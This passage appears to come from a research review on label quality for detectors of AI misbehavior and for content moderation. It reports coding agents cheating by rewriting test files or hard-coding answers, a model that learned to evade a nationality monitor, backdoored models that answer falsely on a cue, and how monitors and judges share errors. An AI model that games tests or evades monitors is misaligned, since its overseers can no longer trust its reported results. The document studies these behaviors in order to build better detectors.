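Newer and larger models are not reliably more robust to label errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped labels in a task where three models classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

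| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, 500 million | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 40% of labels flipped, Qwen2 did little better than guessing, and worse than the smaller and older GPT-2. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so chance clearly affects individual results. Typing errors in 40% of the reviews, by contrast, changed accuracy by less than half a point. The experiment doesn't compare random with patterned flips. TRIVIA+ makes that comparison with a language model, but its patterned errors are the mild kind. Neither experiment tests whether a modern language model stays accurate when its training labels contain errors as consistent as those from the Hausa rules.

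### Toxicity labels biased against identity groups

An average score can also hide how a pattern of label errors affects one kind of case. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, studied this with online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. Detectors trained on such ratings tend to give higher toxicity scores to harmless comments that mention certain religions, races, genders or sexualities. Nanda and colleagues trained nine BERT models on human ratings and averaged their outputs to label new comments. These synthetic labels agreed with the human ones 95% of the time but showed more of this bias.

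The training set combined 878,620 synthetic labels with 46,232 human ones. A detector trained on all of them, with no indication of which were synthetic, had an AUC of about 0.94. A detector trained on the human labels alone did equally well, so adding 19 times as many biased synthetic labels did not improve the AUC. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on the human ones raised it to 0.949.

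To measure bias, Nanda and colleagues paired harmless comments that mention an identity group with harmless comments that don't. An unbiased detector would score the comment mentioning the group as more toxic in half the pairs. The detectors they trained did so in 67.7% to 68.2% of pairs, with the lowest rate coming from the one trained only on human labels. Fine-tuning on human labels made the detector more accurate overall but barely changed its bias. The human labels probably contain much of the same bias, which would explain why adding more of them didn't remove it.

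The gain in AUC from the final fine-tuning was also sensitive to the quality of the synthetic labels. It fell from 0.6 points to 0.1 when better synthetic labels raised agreement with the human ones from 95% to 95.5%. Nanda and colleagues hadn't expected this sensitivity and advise caution in applying their results elsewhere.

### Experiments that depend on hidden checked labels

Many methods for learning from rule labels owe their reported success partly to checked labels, thousands of which developers often set aside to choose a method's settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on eight language tasks without checked labels. The methods did about as well as the rules they had learned from, or worse. Choosing settings with set-aside rule labels worked no better than choosing them at random.

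They then trained a model on only the checked labels. Ten labels per class were enough to beat one of the best rule-based methods on most text classification tasks. Tasks that required finding names in text needed between 50 and 400 checked sentences. When they allowed both kinds of labels, training on the rule labels first and then on the checked ones matched the more elaborate methods. With 50 checked labels per class, the rule labels added less than 1% on six of the eight tasks.

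Checked labels helped most when about half of them matched the rule labels, and performance fell substantially when more than 70% did. This is a problem when misbehavior is rare. In the worked example, 97% of a random sample of checked conversations would confirm the flags, so a team would have to look for contradictions deliberately.

The size of the advantage depends on how good the rules are. Zhang and colleagues found in their 2025 benchmark that rules are more useful on harder tasks. They also rewrote the rules for one of the older tasks, which concerns how chemicals and proteins interact. The rules' precision rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and the number of checked labels needed to match them doubled from about 800 to 1,600. As with the toxicity labels, a modest change in label quality changed the conclusion.

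### When the labeler and the detector share mistakes

Wrong labels in a test set can raise a detector's score if the detector makes the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured this by testing the same detectors on several sets of TRIVIA+ labels. The few-shot judge is the model judge with three labeled examples in its prompt. The consistency check asks a model for several answers and looks for disagreement among them. The table gives F1 scores.

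| Detector | Checked labels | Model-judge labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot judge | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| Judge with optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Consistency check | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

With checked labels, the few-shot judge leads the fine-tuned detector by 0.03. With the model judge's labels, it leads by 0.22 and looks nearly ready to use. Randomly flipping labels lowers every score and puts the fine-tuned detector first by a trivial margin.

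The few-shot judge's score comes partly from mistakes it shares with the labels. The labels are wrong on 25% of answers, and the judge is wrong on 26%. Depending on how much these errors overlap, the two could agree on 49% to 99% of answers. They agree on 93%, so both are wrong on about 22% of answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on fewer than 7%.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Label errors unrelated to a detector's scores don't favor any method. But when the errors and the scores are both related to some third factor, the AUC is biased, and a larger test set doesn't correct the bias.

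Their main example is answer length. A common way to detect false answers is to multiply the probabilities that the model gave to each word it wrote. The product shrinks with every word, so long answers look doubtful. Answers are also commonly labeled by their word overlap with a reference answer, which penalizes long answers too. A detector that only measures length therefore scores well against word-overlap labels, but it comes last against labels from a model judge. Santilli and colleagues compared seven labeling methods with human checks of 450 answers and found that model judges agreed with people most. They still warn against using the same model as both judge and detector.

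Someone who wanted a particular detector to win could exploit this. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that deliberately choosing among labeling methods can improve an individual detector's rank.

Using a different model as the labeler reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested judges that each graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. A team that scores a new detector against an older judge could therefore reject the detector for being right where the judge is wrong.

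A model can also pick up a judge's preferences through training data. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), one copy of the language model Mistral was trained on text written by GPT-4o and another on text written by Gemini 1.5. The copy trained on GPT-4o's text won 55% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but 37% when Gemini was. A detector trained on a judge's labels depends even more directly on that judge, so testing it on more of the same labels mostly measures how well it imitates them.

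Even a judge that works differently may share the mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which pick an option without writing any text. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. The human labels may account for some of this, since raters can follow unwritten conventions.

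Shared errors also make small differences between systems look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

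## Experiments on whether the label names the right behavior

Researchers who inject errors into labels assume that the original labels name the right behavior. Jiang and colleagues tested that assumption by giving each run of a coding agent two labels, one for whether the agent tried to cheat and one for whether it succeeded.

### Attempted and successful cheating

The dataset contains 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. Between turns, it saw its code's results on a file of visible tests. The model could change only its solution in the read-only setting, but could also rewrite the test file in the editable-test setting. Each problem also had 12 tests hidden from the model.

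A run counts as an attempt if the final files show that the agent tampered with the tests, hard-coded the expected answers, treated the visible cases specially or otherwise bypassed the evaluation. It counts as a success if the solution also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones.

Jiang and colleagues trained several detectors on each label and tested them on new problems. Most read the coding model's internal states while it wrote its solution or reread the finished files. For one detector, the researchers showed the model its files, asked whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes" and read the internal states at that point. Another detector used only features of the final files, such as how many test cases the agent removed. The table gives AUCs for the editable-test setting.

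| Detector | Trained on attempts, finding attempts | Trained on successes, finding attempts | Trained on attempts, finding successes | Trained on successes, finding successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states while writing, averaged | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.752 | 0.987 |
| Internal states while writing, strongest signals | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.721 | 0.968 |
| Internal states while rereading | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.819 | 0.927 |
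| Honesty question | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.815 | 0.882 |
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 | 0.782 | 0.833 |

Detectors trained on successes scored 0.133 to 0.650 at ranking attempts, while the same detectors trained on attempts scored 0.962 to 0.998. A one-line rule that checks whether the agent edited the test file is only a crude signal of an attempt, but it scored 0.920, higher than every detector trained on precise records of success.

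Which behavior is "right" depends on what the detector is for. Identifying inflated test scores requires finding successful cheating, and detectors trained on successes were better at that. Their advantage is hard to measure because the test set has only 333 successes, 80% of them on three problems. A developer who wants to discourage cheating needs to find all attempts, including failed ones. If the developer then trains the agent to lower the detector's score, the agent may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that limiting how far training changes the model can prevent this.

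### How scores fall below 0.5

An AUC of 0.133 means that the detector usually scored an honest run higher than an attempt on the same problem. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the editable-test training data succeeded, so the success label marks 97% of them as innocent. Random errors at that rate would leave the ranking intact, but these errors are not random, because whether an attempt succeeds depends on what the agent did.

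Under the success label, failed attempts and honest runs are both negative examples, so training doesn't reward a detector for ranking one above the other. Their order depends on which look more like successful exploits, which pass the visible tests. In this setting, about 21% of honest runs also pass, but only about 5% of attempts do, so a detector that picks up signs of passing will tend to rank honest runs above attempts. Two detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained only to predict whether a run passes ranked attempts at 0.35 and 0.13.

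Another possible explanation was that the detectors had seen few successful examples of tampering, because 97.6% of the successes came from the read-only setting, where no agent could edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues ruled this out by retraining two detectors only on runs with editable tests, using 294 positive examples for each label from the same problems. The detectors scored 0.94 and 0.99 when trained on attempts, but 0.44 and 0.18 when trained on successes.

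Signs of passing don't explain the whole reversal either. Among runs that all failed the visible tests, the detectors trained on successes still scored only 0.47 and 0.16 at ranking attempts. Removing failed attempts from their negative examples raised their overall scores to 0.51 and 0.65, so part of the harm came from training them to classify failed attempts as innocent.

The gap was much smaller in the read-only setting, where 79% of attempts succeeded and the two labels usually agreed. Training on successes lowered most detectors' AUC on failed attempts by about 0.05 to 0.15; the largest drop was from 0.990 to 0.840. Detectors that learned which parts of the agent's output to weigh most heavily lost almost nothing. The reversal did recur in the editable-test setting with a second coding model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors trained on successes had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.70 for detecting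 attempts, compared with 0.84 to 0.995 for detectors trained on attempts.

Even a label that marks attempts to cheat covers only the kinds of cheating in the training data. One detector was trained only on runs where agents could edit the tests, and nearly all the cheating in those runs was test tampering. It scored 0.671 on runs where the tests were read-only and agents hard-coded answers instead. Adding read-only examples to the training data raised the score to 0.997.

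### How good the attempt labels are

These results depend on the attempt labels, most of which came from a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It read the problem, the original and final tests, a structural comparison of the two, the final solution and the test results, then assigned the run to one of eight categories. At first, Jiang and colleagues sent it only runs that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and skipped runs with almost no solution code. They counted every other run as innocent.

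This screen missed 8,413 attempts, about a quarter of those eventually found. Roughly half were failed attempts to hard-code answers in the read-only setting. In most of the others, the agent emptied or gutted the test file and wrote no solution, so the filter on solution length excluded the run. These errors followed a pattern that detectors could learn. Two detectors trained on the original labels ranked the emptied-test runs below honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20. A third reached an AUC of 0.80 despite being trained on the same incorrect labels.

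After the correction, 36,661 runs still had negative labels based only on the rule. In a sample of 901 such runs, the judge found 5 attempts, which suggests about 200 in total. Jiang and colleagues simulated errors at this rate and found that differences of 0.002 to 0.006 between detectors were too small to trust. The exact order of the best detectors is therefore uncertain, but errors this rare can't explain the difference between 0.133 and 0.998.

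Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged 107,035 runs from earlier stages of the collection and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here would be about 58%, which gives a kappa of 0.90. Both judges followed the same instructions, so this kappa shows that they applied the definition in nearly the same way. It couldn't have been used to find attempts in runs that neither judge saw.

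In a small human audit, one annotator reviewed 305 runs without seeing the labels and disagreed with 9 of them. In two of these cases, the judge was clearly wrong to flag a program that always printed the same output, because that output was correct for every input. In five others, the agent had broken the test file or changed its expected answers, which the annotator didn't count as a shortcut. The remaining two were borderline. Most of the disagreements were about what should count as cheating, so a more careful reading of the code wouldn't settle them. The annotator also confirmed all 30 of the rule-based negatives in the audit, but a sample of 30 could easily miss an error rate of several percent.

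The judge and some detectors also used the same evidence. The judge received a structural comparison of the original and final tests, and a simple detector built from that comparison reached an AUC of 0.988 in the editable-test setting. Part of that score may reflect mistakes that the detector shares with the judge.

Detectors that read only internal states don't receive the comparison directly, and they still reached 0.962 to 0.998. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since they also learned from the judge's labels. The audit is better evidence, because the annotator accepted 78 of the 85 accusations from the editable-test setting, so the judge didn't invent most of the tampering. But a team comparing detectors that differ by less than a percentage point would need test labels from people who hadn't seen the judge's evidence.

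The labeling process can easily leak into a detector, as it did in an earlier version of the simple detector. One of its features recorded whether evidence from the comparison was present, which was true only for runs that had gone to the judge. This version reached 0.883 in the read-only setting, where no test could change, because it was detecting which runs the researchers had chosen to judge. Jiang and colleagues discarded it.

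### Cheating with permission

The prompts also make it unclear whether the attempt label indicates cheating. The agent had instructions to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only prompt included a note that a program could recognize the example inputs and print the expected outputs. An agent that wrote such a program was following its instructions, so a detector trained on these runs might learn to detect obedience to a permissive prompt instead of cheating.

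Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing the permission. In the read-only setting, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). Detectors trained on the original data still separated those 37 runs from honest ones, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. In the editable-test setting, the share stayed about the same after "by any means necessary" was removed (19.5%, compared with 16.3%), though the prompt still allowed the agent to edit both files. The detectors therefore recognize the shortcut with or without the phrase. Whether the shortcut is misbehavior depends on what the user asked for, which the label doesn't record.

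### Why deception labels are contested

Labels for strategic deception depend on what a model believed and intended, and Smith and colleagues give several reasons why a transcript may not be enough to determine either.

It can be hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what they expect an opponent to think. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play could be anywhere between the opossum and the poker player. Its owner could learn more by looking skeptical and watching whether the dog changes its approach.

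The same ambiguity appears in a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say that only further experiments could determine which explanation is right. Labeling the model's behavior "deceptive" would accurately describe its effect on the monitor but might misidentify its cause.

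Role-play is a second reason to doubt the labels. Many datasets obtain lies by placing a model in a fictional scenario, as in MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models stay honest under pressure. Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether they would expect to see MASK's prompts in real use. All but the smaller Gemma model found most groups of the prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess who had written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. A model that recognizes a test may be playing a role and expect its readers to know that. But the questions themselves could have raised the suspicion, so these answers don't establish what a model assumed while it was responding to the prompts.

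Instructions can also make it unclear whether a wrong answer is deceptive. Prompts in one dataset stated that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user build a weapon, and requested a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a clumsy attempt to refuse while following the required format, since a model trying to fool the user wouldn't admit it. But they acknowledge that Gemma may have tried to deceive the user and failed to suppress the admission.

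Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes, as Smith and colleagues concluded when Gemini kept saying it was Qwen. They based this partly on a comparison with role-play. Models playing a character from MASK nearly always returned to their real identity when told they could stop role-playing. So did Gemini when its prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen", but when the prompt had simply stated that it was Qwen, Gemini usually kept that identity.

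All three difficulties stem from the problem of inferring beliefs from behavior. Someone who knows what an agent wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. Animals' wants are usually easy to guess, but a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. In a plain conversation, the model also does nothing but speak, so there are no other actions to compare with its words.

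Even without these difficulties, a label can mislead if it answers too narrow a question, as some of MASK's labels do. In one scenario, the model plays a church assistant that knows about a rodent infestation. When a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents, the model says they do but invents reassuring details about where the animals are. MASK labels the reply honest because it doesn't contradict the one fact being tested. A second model that judged whole transcripts often disagreed with MASK's labels, and when Smith and colleagues inspected the disagreements, they often agreed with the second model. They note that this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

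Their argument covers only strategic deception. They think developers can measure and reduce flattery, for example, without determining what the model intended.

### Five proposed workarounds

The simplest proposal is to label known falsehoods and ignore intent. A model that lies strategically has to say something it believes to be false, so a good falsehood detector would also catch strategic lies. Falsehoods are also much easier to elicit than strategic lies. Smith and colleagues reply that labeling a falsehood as "known" still requires determining what the model believes. A model with outdated information is mistaken, a model with a trained trigger may be responding automatically, and a fictional character's lines may not be false in any relevant sense. The proposal also misses deception by selective truth, in which accurate statements create a false overall impression.

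Labelers could instead rely on a model's written reasoning. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is seldom in doubt, and current models have trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but object that labelers would mark every deception without a written plan as honest. The test then could not distinguish a detector of deception from one that only detects talk about deception. Future models may also learn to keep such plans out of their reasoning.

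Researchers can also give a model a belief by training it on many invented documents that treat a claim as true, then train it to deny the claim. They would know both the belief and the lie because they created them. But they still have to check that the model acquired the belief, because implanting beliefs sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. They can't simply ask a model that has learned to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behavior. For example, a model that has learned to treat the user as a woman may give advice that reflects this, even if it won't say so.

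Studying agents at work avoids many of the artificial scenarios. If an agent edits a file and then denies doing so, its action contradicts its statement, which is much stronger evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this research, but they warn that each act has more possible explanations in realistic settings. Much of what looks like deception in these settings may be a habit that training rewarded, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all. Labels for specific acts, like those for coding shortcuts, are still useful because the acts do harm whatever their cause.

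The remaining option is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalizes. Such generalization has precedents in machine learning. For example, researchers have steered a model's behavior fairly well with a signal taken from a single pair of prompts. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether this approach has worked, though they don't predict that it will fail. They add that a developer would want such a test before pausing a deployment because of a detector's alarm.

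They also suggest an experiment that doesn't require labeling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If the detector works, the model that has it should win more than half the time. But it could also win if the detector learned to identify roles in the game, such as the werewolf, instead of lies, so researchers would have to test the detector on several games.

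### Agreement without accuracy

A common defense of deception labels is that several judges agree on them. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge answers from three open-weight models. The judge read each question, the answering model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. To mark an answer as deceptive, it had to identify who would be misled, what they would falsely believe and what evidence showed that this was deliberate. Scored against human annotators' labels, the judge had an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive answers.

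That agreement is high, but it doesn't resolve the disputes that Smith and colleagues describe. When the prompt told the models to state a factually incorrect answer plainly, the judge marked between 67% and 99% of answers as deceptive, depending on the model and dataset. The judge's instructions explicitly count requested deception as deception. Someone who regards these answers as obedience would reject many of the labels, no matter how many judges agreed on them. The judge also has to return a negative label when the evidence is unclear. Judges who read the same reasoning could therefore agree that a model was not deceptive just because it never wrote down its plan.

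Asad and colleagues also asked each model how likely its own answer was to be true. After following an instruction to answer falsely, the models gave average estimates of only 5% to 12%, which suggests that they recognized their answers were false. Low estimates also helped identify deceptive answers that no prompt had requested, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.88 for two of the models.

The result was different for models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. When the cue was present, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true on average. For the Qwen version, these estimates separated false answers from correct ones no better than chance. Asad and colleagues write that such models behave as though they believe the false answers.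 Training may instead have changed what the models report about their beliefs, and the estimates can't distinguish the two explanations. Judges with an answer key would agree that the answers are false, but their agreement wouldn't show whether the answers are lies.

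## What platform data show about who flags what

User flags have a looser definition than any of the labels in those experiments, because each user decides what to flag. Most research on how people decide this concerns social media posts.

### How a flag comes about

To flag a harmful post, someone has to see it, judge it to be wrong, find a category for the complaint and decide that reporting is worth the effort. The reporting propensity is the combined chance of all these steps. If users who see a certain kind of post judge it harmful 80% of the time, find a category for 90% of those complaints and submit 30% of the ones that fit a category, the propensity is about 22%.

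The one available survey figure on how often users report harmful content comes from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which found that only 20% of internet users in 2023 had reported the last harmful item they came across (cited in Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025, *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*). Platforms rarely publish their own flag rates. Meta reported acting on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, but that number doesn't show how often users flag hateful posts or how many they let pass.

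For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people, most from marginalized groups, who had flagged a post within the past month. The interviewees mostly judged posts by their own conscience, and few had read the platform's rules. They picked the category closest to their objection, often without knowing how the platform would interpret it.

Whether interviewees flagged a post depended on what had happened to their earlier flags. One had become selective because the platform ignored so many of them. Another saw a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying and wanted it removed, but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. A platform's past decisions can therefore affect its future labels. If it never acts on some kind of harm, users may stop flagging it, and the harm will then appear to have become rarer.

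Some interviewees also misunderstood how the system works. One "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would go viral and attract more flags, so the platform recorded likes on posts he disapproved of. When a post disappeared from their own feeds, three assumed that the platform had removed it. Zhang and colleagues found that people often flag to protect others and block accounts mainly to protect themselves. A user who only wants to stop seeing an account's posts may therefore block it without flagging anything.

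The design of the form determines what a flag records. Reddit has offered 14 categories in a single step, while YouTube has provided a box for comments. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2025) randomly assigned 2,936 Americans to one of 54 versions of a flagging form. Showing the platform's guidelines made the process seem more transparent, and including a text box made people feel more heard. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of the flags. Shim and Jhaver also recommend letting users highlight the offending part of a post and rate its severity, which would give a detector more precise labels.

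### False news reports on Facebook and Instagram

In *Listen to What They Say*, Etienne and Çelebi (2023) make the strongest case that flags are usable. Both work at Meta, and they studied reports of "false news" that Facebook and Instagram users in France, the UK and the US submitted in June 2020. They sampled 11,463 items from 97.4 million records, with similar numbers from each country and platform. After excluding posts that users had since removed or that were in other languages, they classified the remaining 8,975 themselves.

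Fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of the flagged items as false news, which makes these flags very poor by the usual measure. Etienne and Çelebi argue that this measure is too harsh. Fact-checkers don't review every reported item, and many of the unconfirmed items broke a different rule.

| What the reported item contained | Share of items | Etienne and Çelebi's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed false news | 7% | Correct report |
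| Another controversial or checkable claim | 35% | Credible report |
| A scam, spam or other likely rule violation | 20% | Useful report in the wrong category |
| Doubtful material, such as a personal accusation | 3% | Unclear |
| An opinion, or nothing to check | 34% | Probably dislike or annoyance |

The first three rows add up to 62%, Etienne and Çelebi's estimate of the share relevant to moderators. The flags also included jokes and cartoons that hint at a well-known hoax without stating it, a type of misinformation that Etienne and Çelebi expect automated detection to miss.

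The 62% depends on a charitable assumption. If any part of a post made a claim that someone could reasonably dispute, Etienne and Çelebi assumed that the user had reported it for that reason, so a user who just disliked the post would still count as a credible reporter. They acknowledge that this inflates the figure, though they believe that undetected violations among the rejected items partly offset this. For someone training a detector of false news, 62% would also be the wrong measure of precision, because it includes the scams and spam, which the detector would learn to flag too.

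Many of the irrelevant reports concerned gym selfies or photos of couples, which Etienne and Çelebi suspect users reported out of jealousy. When a post asked people to report somebody else, users often reported the post itself instead.

Users in different countries also reported different things. On Instagram, people in France, the UK and the US reported nearly the same number of distinct items per thousand monthly users (0.78, 0.81 and 0.81). But 58% of the French items were scams, spam or fake offers. The French sample contained 4 obviously false claims, compared with 40 in the British sample and 86 in the American one. On Facebook, the American sample had twice as many controversial claims as the French one.

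Etienne and Çelebi conclude that less false news was circulating in France. That is plausible, but French users may also have been less likely to report the false news they saw, or more likely to report spam as false news. Equal totals can't rule this out, because the number of flags depends on both how common a behavior is and how readily people report it. In either case, a detector trained on the French reports would mostly learn to recognize spam, even though every report had the same label.

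The number of reports on an item is informative but can be misleading. Only about 0.2% of the American Instagram records were distinct items, so the average item appeared roughly 500 times. Some of this repetition came from individuals. Forty-three Instagram users each submitted more than 1,000 reports in 90 days, and one of them reported 37 posts a total of 1,175 times. That user was a good judge, since 10 of those posts ended up in the sample and fact-checkers confirmed that 8 were misinformation. But a system that counted each report as a separate opinion would have given this person far too much influence.

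Etienne and Çelebi then trained a simple model to sort the Instagram items without using the content of the posts. Its only inputs were ten signals, which were reports in categories such as false news, spam, hate speech and "I don't like it". Its F1 was 0.56 for controversial claims and 0.63 for other problematic content in the wrong category. F1 was higher within single countries, at 0.72 for controversial claims in the US and 0.84 for other problematic content in France.

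These are good results for a model that had about 4,000 items to work with and no information about their content. The French score is less impressive than it looks because at least 58% of the French items belonged to the target category, so labeling every item that way would already give an F1 of 0.73 or more. The test set was also small, at about 150 items per country. Still, the experiment shows that the mix of complaints about a post contains information that a single yes-or-no flag lacks.

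### Loyalty to one's own side

People are more likely to flag an attack on their own group than the same attack on an opposing group. Enock and colleagues measured this bias in five preregistered experiments with about 1,580 Americans. Each participant read 48 comments below a news story, half of them abusive and half mildly critical, and flagged any they found offensive and would normally report. The wording was the same whichever group a comment was about. The table gives the percentage of comments participants flagged.

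| Topic | Abuse of own group | Abuse of other group | Criticism of own group | Criticism of other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | 50.5 | 43.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Vaccination | 55.3 | 49.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Climate change | 56.5 | 48.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Abortion | 65.4 | 53.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Abortion, both groups in one feed | 60.4 | 56.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The paper's abstract describes participants as 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own group, but those figures are increases in the odds of flagging. The probability rose by 7% to 22%. Whether a post was abuse or criticism affected flagging much more than which group it targeted.

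However, the bias was much stronger for criticism, which users shouldn't have flagged at all. In the climate experiment, participants were nine times as likely to flag criticism of their own side as criticism of the other side. This matters a lot when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments about a group are abusive, the rest are mildly critical, and one person reads each comment. At the rates from the climate experiment, readers from the group would flag about 57 abusive comments and 455 critical ones, a precision of 11%. Readers from the opposing group would flag 49 abusive comments and 50 critical ones, a precision of 50%.

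If both sides read the same comments in equal numbers, criticism of either group would attract false flags at the same rate. But if each group mostly reads comments about itself, or one group does most of the flagging, the training data would contain many flags on criticism of the group doing the flagging, and a detector could learn to treat such criticism as abuse.

The rates probably exceed those on real platforms, since Enock and colleagues paid their participants and reminded them about the flag button. In the experiment on political parties, Republicans showed the bias and Democrats didn't, but there was no consistent difference between left and right across the other topics.

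### Partisans who are usually right

A biased flagger can still be accurate. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, argue that people may want both to expose falsehoods and to hurt the other side. Someone with both motives will mostly flag false posts from opponents.

Martel and colleagues tested this idea with 2,380 Americans, who scrolled through 80 headlines, 30 of them false. Participants could flag any headline they thought was false or misleading, but had to write an explanation each time. Almost a third flagged nothing. The researchers ranked participants by their hostility to the other party, the strength of their positions and their political knowledge. The more politically motivated half submitted 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines. The other half submitted 5,305 flags, 62% of them on false headlines.

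Martel and colleagues also examined the first six months of Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, a program in which Twitter users flag misleading tweets and write corrections. Of the 4,025 users Twitter had admitted, 74% never wrote a note. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 461 of the flagged tweets, and 79% of the notes on those tweets agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings. The table shows how users whose politics the researchers could infer from the accounts they followed distributed their flags among these tweets.

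| | Misleading tweet | Accurate tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the other side | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| Favors the flagger's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

Users placed 83% of their flags on tweets that favored the other side. Of those flags, 81% were correct, compared with 71% of flags on tweets that favored the flagger's own side. More politically extreme users contributed twice as many flags as moderate users and were equally accurate, so Martel and colleagues advise platforms not to discourage them.

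The accuracy may be somewhat lower for typical flags, because the sample included every tweet with at least three notes but only some of the others. An earlier study of Birdwatch by Allen, Martel and Rand had a similar result. MIT Sloan reports that at least one professional fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of 57 cases.

Flags can be mostly accurate and still biased, because partisans leave some misleading posts unflagged. If users from one party supplied most of the flags, few of the misleading posts that favor that party would be flagged. Checking the flags wouldn't reveal this bias, since four out of five would be correct, but a detector trained on them could learn to associate falsehood with one side's vocabulary.

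### When one group really does misbehave more

A difference in flag rates between two groups may reflect biased flaggers or a real difference in conduct. One way to separate these explanations is to count only the flags that both sides endorse. X's Community Notes shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) covers 218,382 notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Counting only notes that users on both sides had rated as helpful, the paper reported that users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. It rules out a difference in base rates as the explanation.

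One-sided flagging therefore probably does not explain the whole difference. It could explain part of it, because users can rate only the notes that someone has written, and they may write more notes about one party's posts. But a team that adjusted its labels until both parties had equal flag rates would probably remove a real difference along with any bias.

### People who draw the line in different places

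Labelers can also disagree because they define harm differently. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) paid 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and they were not unanimous on about 85% of them. That share is higher than it would be for ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately included more of the kinds that had divided raters in a pilot study.

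Raters' identities and experiences influenced their judgments. With other factors held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for other raters. If a rater who was not LGBTQ+ had a 40% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a 52% chance. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being harassed as for those who did not, perhaps because they had become used to it.

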